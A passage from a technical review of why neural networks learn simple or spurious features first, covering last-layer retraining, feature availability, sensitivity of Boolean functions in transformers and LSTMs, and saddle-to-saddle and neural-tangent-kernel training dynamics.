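Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied what retraining the last layer changes. In one of their datasets, the core feature was the parity of ten binary inputs and the spurious feature was the parity of four others, and the two agreed on 90 per cent of the examples. The hidden units split into two groups. Some kept their large weights on the spurious feature's inputs, while others gradually came to depend on the core feature's inputs. Retraining the last layer helped mainly by lowering the weights on the units that relied on the spurious feature. With unlimited new examples, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly even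 at 99 per cent agreement, though more slowly.

### When the hidden layers mix the features

If each feature has its own hidden units, a new last layer can turn one down without affecting the other. A narrow network may have to represent both in the same units, which makes reweighting less effective. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, worked out such a case for a two-layer linear network that predicts a number $y$.

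Let $s$ be the part of $y$ that the core feature predicts, so that $y=s+\epsilon_c$, where $\epsilon_c$ is noise in the label with variance $\eta_c^2$. During training, the spurious feature, read along its informative direction, equals $y+\epsilon_s$, where $\epsilon_s$ is independent noise with variance $\eta_s^2$. If the network puts weight $\alpha$ on the core feature and $1-\alpha$ on the spurious one, its error is

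$$\alpha s+(1-\alpha)(y+\epsilon_s)-y=-\alpha\epsilon_c+(1-\alpha)\epsilon_s.$$

The expected squared error is $\alpha^2\eta_c^2+(1-\alpha)^2\eta_s^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}.$$

The network therefore uses both features and favours the less noisy one. On test data the spurious feature no longer contains $y$, only $\epsilon_s$. Suppose a single hidden unit carries the whole mixture and the core noise has nine times the variance of the spurious noise. Then $\alpha=0.1$, and the unit's test output is $0.1s+0.9\epsilon_s$. Multiplying this output by ten restores $s$ to full strength but also amplifies the noise, giving $s+9\epsilon_s$. With the variances reversed, $\alpha=0.9$, and rescaling to restore $s$ gives about $s+0.11\epsilon_s$.

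Ye and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for wider hidden layers, as long as they are much narrower than the input. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the test error after retraining the last layer approaches at most $1+\eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$ times the lowest possible error. If it is larger, they prove a lower bound that can grow with the same ratio. Both features are linear in this model, so it shows the effect of predictive power but not of complexity.

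Their experiments with deep networks follow the same pattern. They started from ImageNet weights, trained on digits stacked with photographs, and mislabelled up to 20 per cent of each half. They fitted a new last layer before and after this training and compared the results. Training improved accuracy by 6.7 points when the photographs had less noise than the digits, and reduced it by as much as 12 points when the photographs had more. On Waterbirds, mislabelling 10 per cent of the birds turned a gain of 1.8 points in worst-group accuracy into a loss of 5.5. The standard version of Waterbirds has no noise in the core feature and 5 per cent in the background, which makes it a favourable test for last-layer retraining. Medical images are often noisier. In tests that included medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that retrained models remained susceptible to spurious correlations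 (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*).

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) also questions whether the hidden layers learn the complex feature. It analyses a two-layer ReLU network that has to learn an XOR of two inputs. Without a competing feature, the number of examples the network needs grows only slightly faster than the number of input dimensions. The paper proves that this many examples are not enough when a linear spurious feature is present, and calls it tenuous to assume that networks learn both features and merely weight them badly.

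The optimiser can also change what a probe finds. On the type of data Qiu and colleagues used, Vasudeva and colleagues could read the core feature more accurately, and the spurious feature less accurately, after training with Adam than with SGD. How the probe is fitted also matters. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports a benefit from first transforming the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A poor result from an ordinary probe may therefore understate what the hidden layers contain.

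### When the simple feature only narrows the choice

In the experiments so far, the simple feature alone was enough to determine the label, at least for most examples. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, built a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the simple feature only partly determines the label. The label is whether the photograph shows a car, truck, cat or dog. One digit always appears with cars and cats, and the other with trucks and dogs, so the digit narrows four classes to two, and the network needs the photograph to choose between them.

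Du then tested the network on every combination of digit and photograph. When the digit was the one that went with cars and cats, the network answered "car" or "cat" 99.7 per cent of the time, whatever the photograph showed. With that digit and a photograph of a dog, it answered "cat" 99 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy was 49.2 per cent, but the network distinguished vehicles from animals 96.8 per cent of the time. The errors thus depended on the photograph, which the network used to tell vehicles from animals because the digit did not separate them.

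After Du fitted a new last layer on images without the pairing, accuracy rose to 68.1 per cent, compared with 87.8 per cent for a network trained on the photographs alone. The new layer distinguished vehicles from animals 97.6 per cent of the time. Among the images it got right, it also identified the correct class of the remaining two in about 70 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 89 per cent for the network trained on photographs. Some information about cars versus trucks and cats versus dogs was therefore available to the new layer, but it may not have come from training, because a linear classifier can separate cars from trucks almost as well from the raw pixels.

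## Which features are simple for a network?

Shah and colleagues ranked features by the number of cuts each feature's rule needs. That ranking fits the slab data, but it doesn't explain why Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured colour over shape. A feature's simplicity depends partly on the network and partly on how strongly the input presents the feature. This kind of simplicity is usually called availability, which means how easily a given network can extract a feature, as distinct from how well the feature predicts the label.

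### Availability and predictive power

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Each example starts from two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for a shortcut feature and $z_c$ for a core feature. Given the label $y=\pm1$, each number is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and variance 1. Its sign therefore matches the label with probability $\Phi(\mu)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A $\mu$ of 1.28 gives a predictive power of 90 per cent, and 1.04 gives 85 per cent.

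The network doesn't see these two numbers directly. It receives 100 values,

$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The amplitude $\alpha$ sets how large a feature is in the input without changing how well it predicts the label. Either feature alone needs a single cut, so the number of linear pieces predicts no preference between them.

Both features are noisy, so even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. The researchers therefore compared each network with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the best possible boundary for data of this form. If the two numbers have correlation $\sigma$ within each class, the best weights are in the ratio

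$$w_s : w_c=(\mu_s-\sigma\mu_c):(\mu_c-\sigma\mu_s).$$

In the experiments $\sigma$ was 0.6. When the shortcut is right 85 per cent of the time and the core feature 90 per cent, the ideal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. This classifier is about 90.7 per cent accurate, less than one point better than the core feature alone.

To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues laid a grid of 900 points over the possible values of $z_s$ and $z_c$ and recorded the network's answer at each point. With answers $\hat y=\pm1$, their score amounts to

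$$R=\left|\text{mean of }\hat y\,\text{sign}(z_s)\right|-\left|\text{mean of }\hat y\,\text{sign}(z_c)\right|.$$

A network that uses only the shortcut has $R=1$, and one that uses only the core feature has $R=-1$. The shortcut bias is the network's $R$ minus the ideal classifier's.

Their standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units. When the features were equally predictive, it favoured the one with the larger amplitude. With a large enough difference in amplitude, it favoured the shortcut even though the core feature was more predictive. The bias grew with network depth. It also depended on non-linearity: linear networks stayed fairly close to the ideal classifier, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias. The researchers also kept the amplitudes equal and passed the core feature through extra layers of random non-linear transformations. Networks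 then favoured the feature that had gone through fewer transformations.

The paper explains the effect of non-linearity with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats training a very wide network as fitting a weighted sum of fixed functions. For a linear network and these data, only one such function matters. Rescaling a feature then changes the overall size of the prediction but not its shape, so neither feature gains. A ReLU network has two such functions, and rescaling changes their mix. The difference between its sensitivity to feature 1 and to feature 2 has the same sign as

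$$\alpha_1^2\mu_1^2-\alpha_2^2\mu_2^2.$$

A ReLU network should therefore be more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplitude and $\mu$. In the example above, the shortcut overtakes the core feature once its amplitude is about 1.24 times as large. This result predicts which feature the network favors, but not how strongly. The proof assumes very little variation within each class and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity used to compare predictions.

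In images, a feature can have a larger amplitude by covering more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained a ResNet-18 on them. The network's bias towards the circle grew as the circle got larger relative to the square. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network relied on it too much even when it was less predictive.

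This may be one reason why networks rely on the background more than the bird in Waterbirds photographs. The researchers gradually made the background more predictive of the label, while the bird matched the label 99 per cent of the time. The gap in accuracy between photographs with matching and mismatched backgrounds grew much faster than it would for an ideal classifier. Networks identified birds on mismatched backgrounds more accurately after training on images with larger birds, or with backgrounds partly erased, grey, blurred or noisy. Some of these changes could also make land and water harder to tell apart, so they don't isolate the effect of availability as cleanly as the synthetic data do.

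### When every cue predicts the label perfectly

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made the competing cues equally predictive. They used pictures of simple shapes on a black background, and gave each of three classes its own colour, scale, shape and orientation. Any of the four cues was enough to classify every training image. The test images contained all combinations of the cues, so a network that used only colour would score 100 per cent when the images were labelled by colour and 33.3 per cent when they were labelled by any other cue.

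A fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, each trained from ten random starts, all relied overwhelmingly on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer performed at chance on every other cue, while the ResNet learned a little from the others. When colour no longer predicted the class, the networks relied on scale instead. On photographs of faces with two classes, they relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age, though these preferences were weaker. Those three cues together didn't account for the networks' perfect accuracy on ordinary test images, so the photographs probably contained another, unlabelled cue.

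Scimeca and colleagues then asked how much of the space of possible weights leads to each solution. They first trained a ResNet-20 on images in which only one cue predicted the label, so that it learned to use that cue. They then moved its weights in a random direction and trained it again on images in which all four cues predicted the label. The further they could move the weights before the network switched to another cue, the larger the first cue's basin of attraction. They also estimated each cue's complexity as the number of parameters a ResNet-20 needs to learn that cue's labels with less than 1 per cent training error.

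| Cue | Preference of the ResNet-20 | Size of basin | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1st | 1st | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2nd | 3rd | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3rd | 2nd | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4th | 4th | More than 273,000 |

A network that started from the colour solution still used colour even after its weights were moved far from it, while networks that started from other solutions drifted towards colour. Along a path of near-zero training loss from a colour solution to an orientation solution, the networks relied mainly on colour until close to the end. Both results fit the view that colour solutions occupy far more of the weight space than the others. Scimeca and colleagues connect this view with Valle Pérez and colleagues' finding that random weights mostly produce simple functions. But distance is only a rough guide to volume in a space with many thousands of dimensions, and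 shape ranked above scale in basin size although the networks preferred scale.

### Sensitivity, and a reversal between two architectures

Experiments with strings of bits suggest that a feature's simplicity depends partly on the network, even though three very different image networks all relied on colour. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compares transformers, which relate all positions in a sequence to each other, with LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward.

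LSTMs and transformers were both trained on two tasks with 40-bit strings. One was to compute the parity of all 40 bits. The other was to compute a sparse parity, which depends on only four of the bits, and the network has to discover which four. LSTMs learned the full parity easily, but on the sparse one they memorised the 30,000 training strings and stayed near chance on new ones. Transformers learned the sparse parity but struggled to fit the full one.

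The reversal fits how the two architectures work. An LSTM can compute full parity with one bit of memory that it flips whenever it reads a 1. For a sparse parity, it must also keep track of which positions count. A transformer can in principle pick out the four relevant positions of a sparse parity directly, but it must combine all 40 for full parity.

The measure that Bhattamishra and colleagues use for simplicity is sensitivity. For a function $f$ of $n$ bits, the sensitivity at an input $x$ is the number of single bits whose reversal changes the output. Its average over all $2^n$ inputs is the average sensitivity, and dividing by $n$ gives a number between 0 and 1. On three bits, parity and majority (which returns the more common bit) compare as follows:

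| Input | Number of such inputs | Parity: reversals that change the output | Majority: reversals that change the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| One 1 and two 0s | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Two 1s and one 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | | 3 | 1.5 |
| Average divided by 3 | | 1 | 0.5 |

Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, because reversing any bit changes it. Reversing a bit changes the majority of three bits only if the vote is two to one and the bit is on the winning side. The parity of four bits out of 40 has an average sensitivity of 4, or 0.1 when divided by the input length, compared with 1 for the parity of all 40 bits.

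Average sensitivity is closely related to polynomial degree. With inputs and outputs of $\pm1$, it equals the sum of each term's degree multiplied by its squared coefficient. Majority on three bits is

$$\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3)-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3,$$

which gives $3\cdot\tfrac14\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot3=1.5$, as in the table.

Transformers are more biased towards functions of low sensitivity than LSTMs are. When Bhattamishra and colleagues drew weights from a wide range, untrained transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, and LSTMs did so much less often. The difference was smaller with the usual initial weights. They also trained both architectures on 1,000 strings with random labels. Random labels don't imply any particular rule for other strings, so the fitted function reflects the network's bias. Sensitivity started low and rose during training in both architectures, but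 it ended lower in the transformers.

This preference can protect against wrong labels. When 5 to 20 per cent of the training labels for the sparse parity were wrong, transformers still learned the true rule, and their predictions differed from the training labels only on the mislabelled examples. After very long training, some of them memorised the wrong labels too. With 10 per cent noise, transformers also learned ten randomly chosen functions, each depending on five of 50 input bits, while LSTMs stayed below 75 per cent accuracy on new strings.

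Bhattamishra and colleagues don't claim that low sensitivity directly explains the success on sparse parities. They found no consistent difference in sensitivity between the architectures on two datasets of film reviews. The advantage on sparse functions also disappeared when the strings varied in length.

### Noise in the inputs

A preference for low sensitivity can also lead a network to the wrong function. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) flipped some of the input bits in the training data, rather than the labels, and then tested networks on clean inputs. On sparse majorities with an odd number of relevant bits, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. Transformers also learned a parity of four bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs did. But on randomly chosen sparse functions, transformers typically failed on clean inputs,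 even when their accuracy on noisy inputs was close to the best possible.

For parity and majority, the best rule for noisy inputs is also the right rule for clean ones. To see why, write each function as a polynomial. If each bit is wrong with probability $p$, the noise multiplies a term of degree $k$ by $(1-2p)^k$, so it shrinks the high-degree terms most. The best prediction from a noisy input is the sign of the shrunken polynomial. Parity has a single term, and shrinking it doesn't change its sign when $p$ is below one half. The majority polynomial also keeps its sign at every input.

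For other functions, noise changes the best rule. Suppose the label is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and each bit is flipped with probability 0.25. When the network receives 111, the chance that the clean input was also 111 is $0.75^3$, or 42 per cent. This is less than half, so the best prediction is always 0. That constant rule has an average sensitivity of zero, compared with 0.75 for the true function.

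In this example, a network with no simplicity bias would also learn the wrong rule if it had enough noisy data. The bias makes a difference when the true function and a simpler one are about equally accurate on noisy inputs. Peters and colleagues constructed such a case, and the transformers learned the wrong function. LSTMs have a weaker bias toward simple functions, but they generally failed even with little noise.

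### Perceptrons and transformers on noisy parities

*Sometimes less is more* compares transformers with multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks). Each feature in its datasets occupies $d$ bits of the input and equals the parity of a hidden half of those bits. A larger $d$ makes the feature less available, and making the feature disagree with the label on a chosen share of examples lowers its predictive power. Availability and predictive power are therefore both known before training.

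With one perfectly predictive feature, 8,000 training examples and 10,000 training steps, both architectures reliably learned parities with $d$ up to 16. With ten times as many examples, the perceptron reached 22 bits, but the transformer's test accuracy on an 18-bit feature fell from 76 to 50 per cent. Its training accuracy was also only 51 per cent, so training ended before it could fit the data. When the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, the transformer learned the 18-bit feature perfectly from 80,000 examples. So whether a parity is too complex for a transformer can depend on how long it trains.

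When the features were noisy, the transformers handled low predictive power better, while the perceptrons handled long parities better. The perceptrons often memorised wrong labels. However, only the transformers used dropout and weight decay, which discourage memorisation, and the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting. The difference in noise tolerance therefore may not be due to the architecture alone.

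Two further experiments tested which feature a network uses when more than one is predictive. In one, an 8-bit feature was right 85 per cent of the time, and the other feature had 6 to 12 bits and was right 50 to 100 per cent of the time. With 80,000 or more examples, both architectures learned to use the more predictive feature in every case, though the transformer took more training steps. So on these data, a network could learn to use the less available feature if it was more predictive.

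The other experiment had five short features that were each right 60 per cent of the time and one longer feature that was always right. If the short features err independently, a majority vote over them is right 68 per cent of the time. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training data almost perfectly but made little use of the longer feature when it had 10 or more bits. If the short features had only two bits each, the networks could rely on the longer one at up to 12 bits. When every batch contained new examples, which rules out memorisation, the perceptrons improved but the transformers often got worse.

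### The charge of circularity

The objection that Marty and colleagues' description length is circular may also apply to other measures of simplicity. If "simple" only means "learned first", the claim that networks prefer simple features is true by definition and explains nothing.

Some definitions invite the objection. Hermann and colleagues introduce availability as whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than its statistics would justify, which describes the outcome. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define a shortcut by the behaviour of the trained network. They look at pairs of examples that one feature places in the same class and another places in different classes. The shortcut is the feature that the network wrongly follows more often on such pairs. They prove that any network with some errors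 and some correct answers has a shortcut relative to the core feature. We learn little about networks from this, because a network's own predictions, treated as a feature, usually satisfy the definition. Their theorem that networks learn features with higher explained variance first is more informative, because explained variance doesn't depend on which feature the network ends up using.

Hermann and colleagues avoid a circular definition of availability by setting the amplitude or object size before training. Availability could have had no effect on what the networks learned, and it had almost none in linear networks.

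Scimeca and colleagues' parameter count is harder to classify because it requires trained networks. But they trained those networks on one cue at a time, and a cue that is easy to learn alone is not necessarily the one a network prefers when others are present. The agreement between the count and the order of preference is therefore a real finding, though only for four cues. It does not explain why colour takes fewer parameters than orientation.

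A stricter answer to the objection uses only measures that one can compute before training. Their record is mixed:

| Measure | What it requires | Results that it fits | Results that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cuts | The rule | Linear coordinates beat slabs, and five-slabs beat seven-slabs | The preference between two linear features of different amplitude; cases where the linear feature lies along a direction to which the architecture responds weakly |
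| Amplitude or number of pixels | The input | ReLU networks favour larger features, even less predictive ones | Linear networks, which show little such preference |
| Linear readability in an untrained network | The input and the architecture | Colour beats shape, and shape beats texture | Not tested widely enough to say |
| Average sensitivity | The rule | Transformers learn a sparse parity more easily than a full one | LSTMs, which show the opposite; transformers' failures with 5 relevant bits out of 100, where sensitivity is at most 0.05 |
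| Number of bits in a parity | The rule | Longer parities are harder for perceptrons and transformers | How the difficulty changes with the amount of data and training, which differs between the two |

Measures that depend only on the rule can't predict a reversal between architectures, because the rule is the same for both. Readability in an untrained network can differ between architectures. This makes it the most promising of these measures for natural images, where nobody can write down the rule for recognising a bird. The main evidence for it comes from the three features in Hermann and Lampinen's images.

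The results for sensitivity also come mostly from datasets with a single feature. They show which rules a network can learn, but not whether it would rely on the easier rule when two are available. That is a further assumption, and the two-feature experiment in *Sometimes less is more* shows that it can fail when the harder feature is more predictive and there is plenty of data.

For networks that learn to generate data instead of labels, *Unlearnable phases of matter* proposes measuring the conditional mutual information between two distant parts of the data, which is how much one part reveals about the other once the part between them is known. The paper proves that, for a restricted model of gradient-based learning, certain distributions in which this information persists over long distances are hard to learn. In one test, a convolutional network failed to learn the overall parity of the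 error signals from a quantum error-correcting code once the error rate exceeded 10.9 per cent, the point at which such long-range dependence appears. Even this measure requires some knowledge of the architecture. Distance means separation along the sequence for a recurrent network, but for a transformer or a deep convolutional network, the number of variables that must be considered together can matter more than their distance apart.

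## Why is the simple feature learned first?

A weight gets a large gradient only if changing it would change the network's output in a way that correlates with the residuals. Simple features usually meet this condition from the start of training, while a complex feature may produce almost no gradient until other weights have grown. Most explanations of the order of learning are versions of this idea. They differ in how much they assume about the network, and each is exact only in a setting simpler than the networks it is meant to explain.

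### The first gradient step

The theorem of Shah and colleagues concerns a stripped-down dataset with one linear coordinate and one 3-slab coordinate. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $\varepsilon$ is an independent coin flip of $\pm1$, and

$$x_1=y,\qquad x_2=\frac{y+1}{2}\,\varepsilon .$$

Positive examples therefore lie at $-1$ or $+1$ on the slab coordinate, and negative examples lie at 0. The other $d-2$ coordinates are Gaussian noise. Either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is enough to determine the label, but their correlations with it are very different:

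$$E[y\,x_1]=E[y^2]=1,\qquad E[y\,x_2]=\tfrac12E[\varepsilon]+\tfrac12(-1)(0)=0 .$$

The network has $k$ hidden ReLU units and computes $f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x)$. The output weights $v_j$ stay fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt k$, and training changes only the input weights. The loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-yf(x))$, which reaches zero once the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Until then its derivative with respect to $f$ is $-y$, so every example pulls with the same force. A ReLU unit passes the derivative on only when it is active, meaning that $w_j\cdot x>0$. The gradient for the weight from coordinate $i$ to unit $j$ is therefore

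$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}}=-v_j\,E\big[\mathbb 1\{w_j\cdot x>0\}\;y\,x_i\big].$$

For the linear coordinate, $y\,x_1$ always equals 1, so the gradient is $-v_j$ times the share of examples on which the unit is active. With small random weights, the many noise coordinates contribute far more to the unit's input than $x_1$ or $x_2$ does. So the unit is active on about half the examples, regardless of their label, and the gradient is about $-v_j/2$.

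On the slab coordinate $y\,x_2$ is 0 for negative examples and $\varepsilon$ for positive ones. A quarter of all examples lie at $+1$ and a quarter at $-1$, which gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{2j}}=-\frac{v_j}{4}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_{1j}+w_{2j}}{\lVert\bar w_j\rVert}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_{1j}-w_{2j}}{\lVert\bar w_j\rVert}\right)\right].$$

Here $\bar w_j$ holds the unit's weights on the noise coordinates, and $\Phi$ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The two terms are the probabilities that the unit is active at $x_2=+1$ and at $x_2=-1$. A unit with random weights is almost equally likely to be active at both values, so the two terms nearly cancel. The ratio of $w_{2j}$ to $\lVert\bar w_j\rVert$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. The slab's gradient is therefore about 1/17 of the linear coordinate's with 50 coordinates, and about 1/250 with 10,000.

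Later steps widen the gap. With step size $\eta$, each step adds about $\eta v_j/2$ to the unit's linear weight. Once this weight is large enough to dominate the noise, a unit with positive $v_j$ is active on every positive example and on no negative one. It then responds equally to both sides of the slab, so the difference in the brackets is nearly zero. A unit with negative $v_j$ is active only on negative examples, where $x_2$ is 0 anyway. When the scores approach 1, the linear weights are about $2/\sqrt k$ in size, while the slab weights are still near their initial size.

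The calculation depends on a coordinate's correlation with the label, not on the number of cuts it needs. If positive examples lay at $+1$ three quarters of the time, the slab coordinate would still need two cuts, but its first gradient would be a quarter as large as the linear coordinate's. The theorem also covers only a constant number of steps and ends just before the loss reaches zero. It shows what the network learns first, but not what happens under long training with a loss such as cross-entropy, which never reaches zero.

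### Strong correlations before weak ones

When the initial weights are small, a network learns the parts of a task in a particular order, even if all of them correlate with the input. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) solves this case exactly for a two-layer linear network, $\hat y=W_2W_1x$. Such a network computes only linear functions, but its training is non-linear because the weights of the two layers multiply each other.

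Suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and of equal variance, and the loss is squared error. The singular value decomposition of the correlations between inputs and outputs then splits the task into modes. Each mode pairs one direction in the input with one direction in the output, and its singular value $s$ measures how strongly the two vary together. If the initial weights line up with the modes, the network learns each mode independently.

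Let $u$ and $v$ be the first-layer and second-layer weights for one mode. The network has learned the product $a=uv$, and the mode contributes $\frac12(s-uv)^2$ to the loss. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with very small steps),

$$\frac{du}{dt}=v(s-uv),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=u(s-uv).$$

The product rule gives

$$\frac{da}{dt}=v\frac{du}{dt}+u\frac{dv}{dt}=(u^2+v^2)(s-a).$$

The difference $u^2-v^2$ never changes, because its derivative is $2uv(s-uv)-2uv(s-uv)=0$. If $u$ and $v$ start equal they stay equal, so $u^2=v^2=a$ and

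$$\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a).$$

This is the equation for logistic growth. Dividing by $a(s-a)$ and integrating yields $\ln\frac{a}{s-a}=2st+\ln\frac{a_0}{s-a_0}$, where $a_0$ is the starting value, or

$$a(t)=\frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)e^{-2st}},\qquad t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln(s/a_0-1)}{2s}.$$

The second formula gives the time at which a mode is half learned. With $a_0=0.001$, this time is about 1.33 for a mode of strength 3 and about 3.45 for a mode of strength 1. The weak mode has reached only 1.4 per cent of its final value when the strong mode is half learned, and only 6 per cent when the strong mode is 99 per cent learned.

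In a single-layer network, by contrast, the one weight $b$ follows $db/dt=s-b$, so starting from zero it reaches half its final value at $t=\ln 2\approx0.69$ whatever the strength $s$. With whitened inputs, the order in which features are learned therefore comes from depth. The two-layer equation has the factor $a$ because each layer's weight scales the other layer's gradient, and both weights are tiny at the start.

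*A mathematical theory of semantic development* explains why a network that learns the properties of objects tells broad categories apart before narrow ones. The network learns distinctions with larger singular values first. For example, water birds and land birds differ in more properties than ducks and gulls do, so the broad distinction has the larger singular value and the network learns it earlier.

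The linear-network solution is only an analogy for two features that predict the same label. A linear network with a single output has only one mode, because one row of correlations has only one singular value. If the bird and the background both feed one logit, the solution does not determine which is learned first.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested this analogy on a convolutional network. They added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that depended on the digit, so both the digit's shape and the pixel predicted the label. To measure how much the network relied on each, they used images whose pixel belonged to a different digit. With SGD, the network relied on the shape alone for much of early training and began to use the pixel later, roughly as a linear network learns a strong mode before a weak one. It learned the pixel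 second even though the pixel's rule is about as simple as a rule can be. Muon, a newer optimiser, learned both together. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage and the network relied on the pixel instead, which fits Hermann and colleagues' results on amplitude. The match with the linear theory is qualitative, and the researchers describe it only as a good mental model.

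### Plateaus and saddle points

When the network learns the two modes of strength 3 and 1 together, the loss starts near $\frac12(3^2+1^2)=5$, drops to about 0.5 once the strong mode is learned, stays there for a while, and then drops to zero. The flat stretches occur near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The points with no mode learned and with only the strong mode learned are both saddles. Close to a saddle, the equation for an unlearned mode reduces to $da/dt\approx2sa$, so the mode grows exponentially from almost nothing at a rate set by its strength. The loss barely changes while the mode is still small. Making $a_0$ ten times smaller delays a mode by $\ln(10)/(2s)$, which is about 0.4 for the strong mode and 1.15 for the weak one.

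Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this picture beyond linear networks. They count units, which are hidden neurons in a fully connected layer, kernels in a convolutional layer and heads in an attention layer. A simple function is one that the architecture can express with few units. Their argument has three parts:

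1. Any point where a narrow network has zero gradient also exists in every wider network of the same kind. One can add a neuron whose weights are all zero, or split a neuron into two copies that share its output weight. The function stays the same, and so does the zero gradient. Under mild conditions these points are saddles of the wider network.
2. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical for ever. A network in such a state behaves like a narrower one throughout training, unless something perturbs it.
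3. Starting from small weights, training leaves each saddle along a path on which the network has only one or a few more effective units than before. It then approaches the saddle that belongs to that larger number.

The first two parts are theorems for a broad class of architectures. For the third, Zhang, Saxe and Latham analyse two-layer networks and find two causes. In linear networks, the data separate the growth rates of different directions, and all units grow together along the strongest one, as in the solution above. In linear self-attention (attention without its usual softmax) and other networks whose units are quadratic in their input weights, the random starting values make the units grow at different rates. The equation $dv/dt=v^2$, with solution $v(t)=1/(1/v_0-t)$, illustrates this. A unit that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at time 99, when a unit that started at 0.008 has reached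 only 0.04.

The two causes lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed:

| Change | Two-layer linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Directions in the data made equally strong | Only the initial plateau remains | Plateaus shorten but remain |

More heads shorten the plateaus because the largest starting values in a bigger random sample lie closer together.

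In ReLU networks, a solution with few units has few kinks. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' ranking of features by number of cuts, and gives some reason to expect a linear coordinate to be learned before a five-slab one. But Zhang, Saxe and Latham did not test two redundant features against each other, and they identify cases their account does not cover. With large random initial weights, training usually does not pass near the saddles. Networks with tanh units start out as the linear theory predicts, because tanh is almost linear near zero, but nothing then guides them to a saddle with one effective unit. For deep networks, the researchers offer simulations and a conjecture.

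*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies the directions along which gradient descent leaves the first saddle when a deep ReLU network starts with small weights. In the best of these directions, the largest singular value of the weights in layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other. The deeper layers therefore tend towards rank one, but the guarantee is weak, since the guaranteed factor reaches 2 only at layer 16.

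In attention models, some weights barely change until others have changed. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a model in which the weights outside the attention block quickly settle into a rank-one pattern. The query and key weights, which set how strongly one position attends to another, stay near their initial size throughout this stage because the linear term in their equations is zero at the start. The slab coordinate stalls for a similar reason.

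Whether an attention layer learns features one at a time also depends on how its weights are parameterized. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), a model with separate query and key weights has $2^d$ families of fixed points, one for every subset of $d$ directions in the data. It learns the directions one at a time, from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. If a single matrix replaces the query and key weights, there are only two families, one with nothing learned and one with everything learned, and the loss falls in a single drop.

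### Smooth functions before oscillating ones

Plateaus disappear in very wide networks with large enough initial weights, but an order remains. In this regime the weights move so little that the output is nearly a linear function of them. Let $r_j$ be the residual on training example $j$, with squared loss, and let $g_j$ be the gradient of the network's output on that example with respect to all the weights. Gradient flow moves the weights by $\sum_j r_j g_j$ per unit of time. The output on example $i$ therefore changes at the rate

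$$\frac{df_i}{dt}=\sum_j K_{ij}\,r_j,\qquad K_{ij}=g_i\cdot g_j .$$

The matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel evaluated on the training examples, and in this regime it stays essentially constant. Since the labels are fixed, $dr/dt=-Kr$. Writing the residuals in terms of the eigenvectors of $K$ separates the equations, and the component along the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_m$ obeys

$$r_m(t)=e^{-\lambda_m t}\,r_m(0).$$

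A component with eigenvalue 1 falls to 1 per cent of its initial size by time 4.6, while one with eigenvalue 0.01 takes until time 460.

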